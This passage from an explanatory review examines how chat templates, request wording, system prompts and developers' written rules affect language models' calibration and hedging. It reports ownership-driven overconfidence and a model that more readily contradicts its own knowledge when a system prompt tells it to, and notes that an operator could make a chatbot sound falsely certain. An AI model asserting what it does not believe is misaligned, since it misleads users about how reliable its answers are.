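| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

On average, tuning worsened calibration by 13.1 points and the template by another 2.7. The template made calibration worse in every model. Its effect was almost as large as tuning's in the smaller Llama model, slightly larger than tuning's in the larger one, and very small in the small Qwen model.

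"Tuning" here covers everything the developers did between the base model and the released one. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two formats also introduced the question in different words. Still, the same weights gave less reliable probabilities inside the template, so the format has some effect of its own.

The researchers then asked the models about each of the four options separately. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage, and one of seven labels. Tuned models were again worse calibrated than base models on average. Adding the template increased the average error by 1.6 points for "true", 5.9 for percentages and 4.8 for labels.

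### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat template makes models overconfident by marking an answer as their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, an effect they call "ownership bias". The difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for labels.

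If the models were mainly agreeing with the user, the pattern would have been the opposite. The researchers suggest that models treat having given an answer as evidence for it, since they would otherwise have given a different one. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 7.6 to 22.2 points, and on open-ended questions.

The researchers inserted every option, including the wrong ones, into the assistant's turn. This kept the answers identical, but an answer counted as the model's "own" because the transcript labeled it that way, not because the model had chosen it. One version also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so part of the effect could come from the word "your".

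Presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration, by as much as 26 points for labels. The researchers propose this as an easy way to get more reliable confidence scores. On MMLU, however, three of every four options were wrong, so almost any general drop in confidence would improve calibration. If a model's stated confidence were 80% for every option, its calibration error would be 55 points. Lowering it to 60% would reduce the error to 35 points, but the model would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

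Adding up a model's confidence in each of the four options also reveals overconfidence, without relying on that error measure. Only one option can be right, so the total should be 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

These experiments measured confidence but not wording, because the models answered with a letter, a number or a label and had no chance to write "I think". In ordinary chat, the model's answer is always in the assistant's turn, so the same bias might also discourage hedges, but nobody seems to have checked. Researchers could test this by asking a tuned model the same open-ended questions with and without its chat template, with wording and temperature fixed, and counting the hedges.

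Two related findings make such an effect plausible. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates reduce the variety of meanings and topics in tuned models' writing. Yang and colleagues had a base Llama model write answers, with a smaller tuned model supplying a word whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Evidently, a few words in the style of an assistant can make a base model's writing more predictable. A template may similarly indicate what kind of text comes next, and if that kind of text rarely contains hedges, the model will rarely write them.

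### The wording of the request

Asking models for epistemic markers makes them use more, and asking for a direct answer makes them use fewer. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment by a high-school student, put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model got every question three times, once alone, once with an invitation to add caveats, and once with a demand for a straight answer that included the words "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the hedging in the 900 answers from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

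| Prompt | Factual questions | Questions of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Question alone | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The experiment's prompts tell the model whether to hedge, although they are presented as differing in how commanding they are. The results therefore mostly show that models follow instructions about hedging. Following them can make an answer worse. For example, when asked whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku answered no, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

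The middle row, where the models received no instruction, is more relevant to ordinary use. The models hedged moderately on opinions and almost never on facts. Most of the factual questions were easy, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, so an absence of hedges was usually appropriate. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how much a model hedges when it gets a fact wrong. The scores are also approximate, since a human rater gave the same score for only 67 of 100 answers, though 92 were within a point.

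The wording of a request can also change what a hedge means. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, gave eight models 104 questions in five phrasings, including one that asked what experts generally hold and one that asked for the model's personal position. How often the models used phrases such as "I think" could change considerably without a matching change in how opinionated their answers were. In reply to "What is your view?", "I think" may only identify whose view it is, and counting it as a sign of doubt would then make the model seem less sure than it is.

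A prompt can even make a model express doubt that has little to do with the question. Ling and colleagues had three current models label logic problems "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

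When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option, the models answered about 66% of these abandoned problems correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but a model that could solve only a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would score about the same. The abandoned problems were also harder than average, since the models had answered about 79% of all the problems correctly before the option was added. There was therefore some basis for expressing doubt, but the prompt largely determined whether the models did so.

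### System prompts

Most chat products begin each conversation with standing instructions, called a system prompt, that users normally don't see. Milička and colleagues tested a long, leaked ChatGPT system prompt on GPT-3.5-turbo and found a large shift in style across all kinds of text. With the leaked prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a one-line instruction. The researchers didn't report hedges separately, but the result shows that a system prompt can change a model's style about as much as switching to another model.

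Some system prompts address caveats directly. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), published in September, tells the model to be concise, keep disclaimers and caveats brief, and spend most of the response on the main answer. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the previous version lacked this instruction. The new prompt also discourages the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which can make a claim sound more certain.

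But the same prompt also instructs Claude to express doubt. Claude should say when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true, and when it can't verify a name, figure or fact it gives. If it has no real basis for giving one, it should say it doesn't know rather than guess. For legal and financial questions, it should provide facts instead of confident recommendations.

A model can follow all these instructions by writing "probably" or "I couldn't verify this date", which takes only a few words. In practice, it may follow the instruction to be brief more often than the instruction to admit uncertainty, because it can apply the first to every answer but must recognise which claims are doubtful to apply the second. In Moon's experiments, asking for a short reply sharply reduced abstention, which suggests that this is a real risk.

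No published test seems to have compared Claude's hedging with and without the line about caveats. An outsider could run one by sending the model the same questions through Anthropic's API, once with the full published prompt and once with that line removed. The result would still be incomplete, because users may also talk to the model under other instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one core version, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

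Updates to these prompts don't apply to the programming interface, according to the same page. Researchers who test models through such an interface usually write their own instructions or use none. An app's system prompt therefore can't explain a lack of hedges in those studies, though a researcher's own request for concise answers might.

Models also differ in how readily they assert what they are instructed to. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, complies more often than recent Claude models with system-prompt instructions to contradict its own knowledge. A business running a chatbot could in principle use a system prompt to make it sound certain regardless of the model's own probabilities.

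### Developers' written rules

Some developers also publish broader rules that guide training as well as use. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as setting its models' default behaviour for matters such as honesty, factuality and style. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A customer who asks for short, direct answers can therefore override a default on style.

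The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The same list included an instruction to be "thorough but efficient". OpenAI has had a written rule asking for expressions of uncertainty since 2024, so it is unlikely to have set out to remove them altogether. But a written rule only states what a developer wants. Guo and Wolfe introduced their tests to measure how well models follow the Model Spec, and they describe bringing the models into line with it as continuing work.

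Anthropic's prompt lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue and explain why a longer one is better. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes a looser policy, under which Grok 4 may make "politically incorrect statements" if it can support them well. These rules govern how bluntly a model discusses controversial subjects and don't cover how it should word an uncertain answer to a factual question, such as what the capital of Mauritania is.
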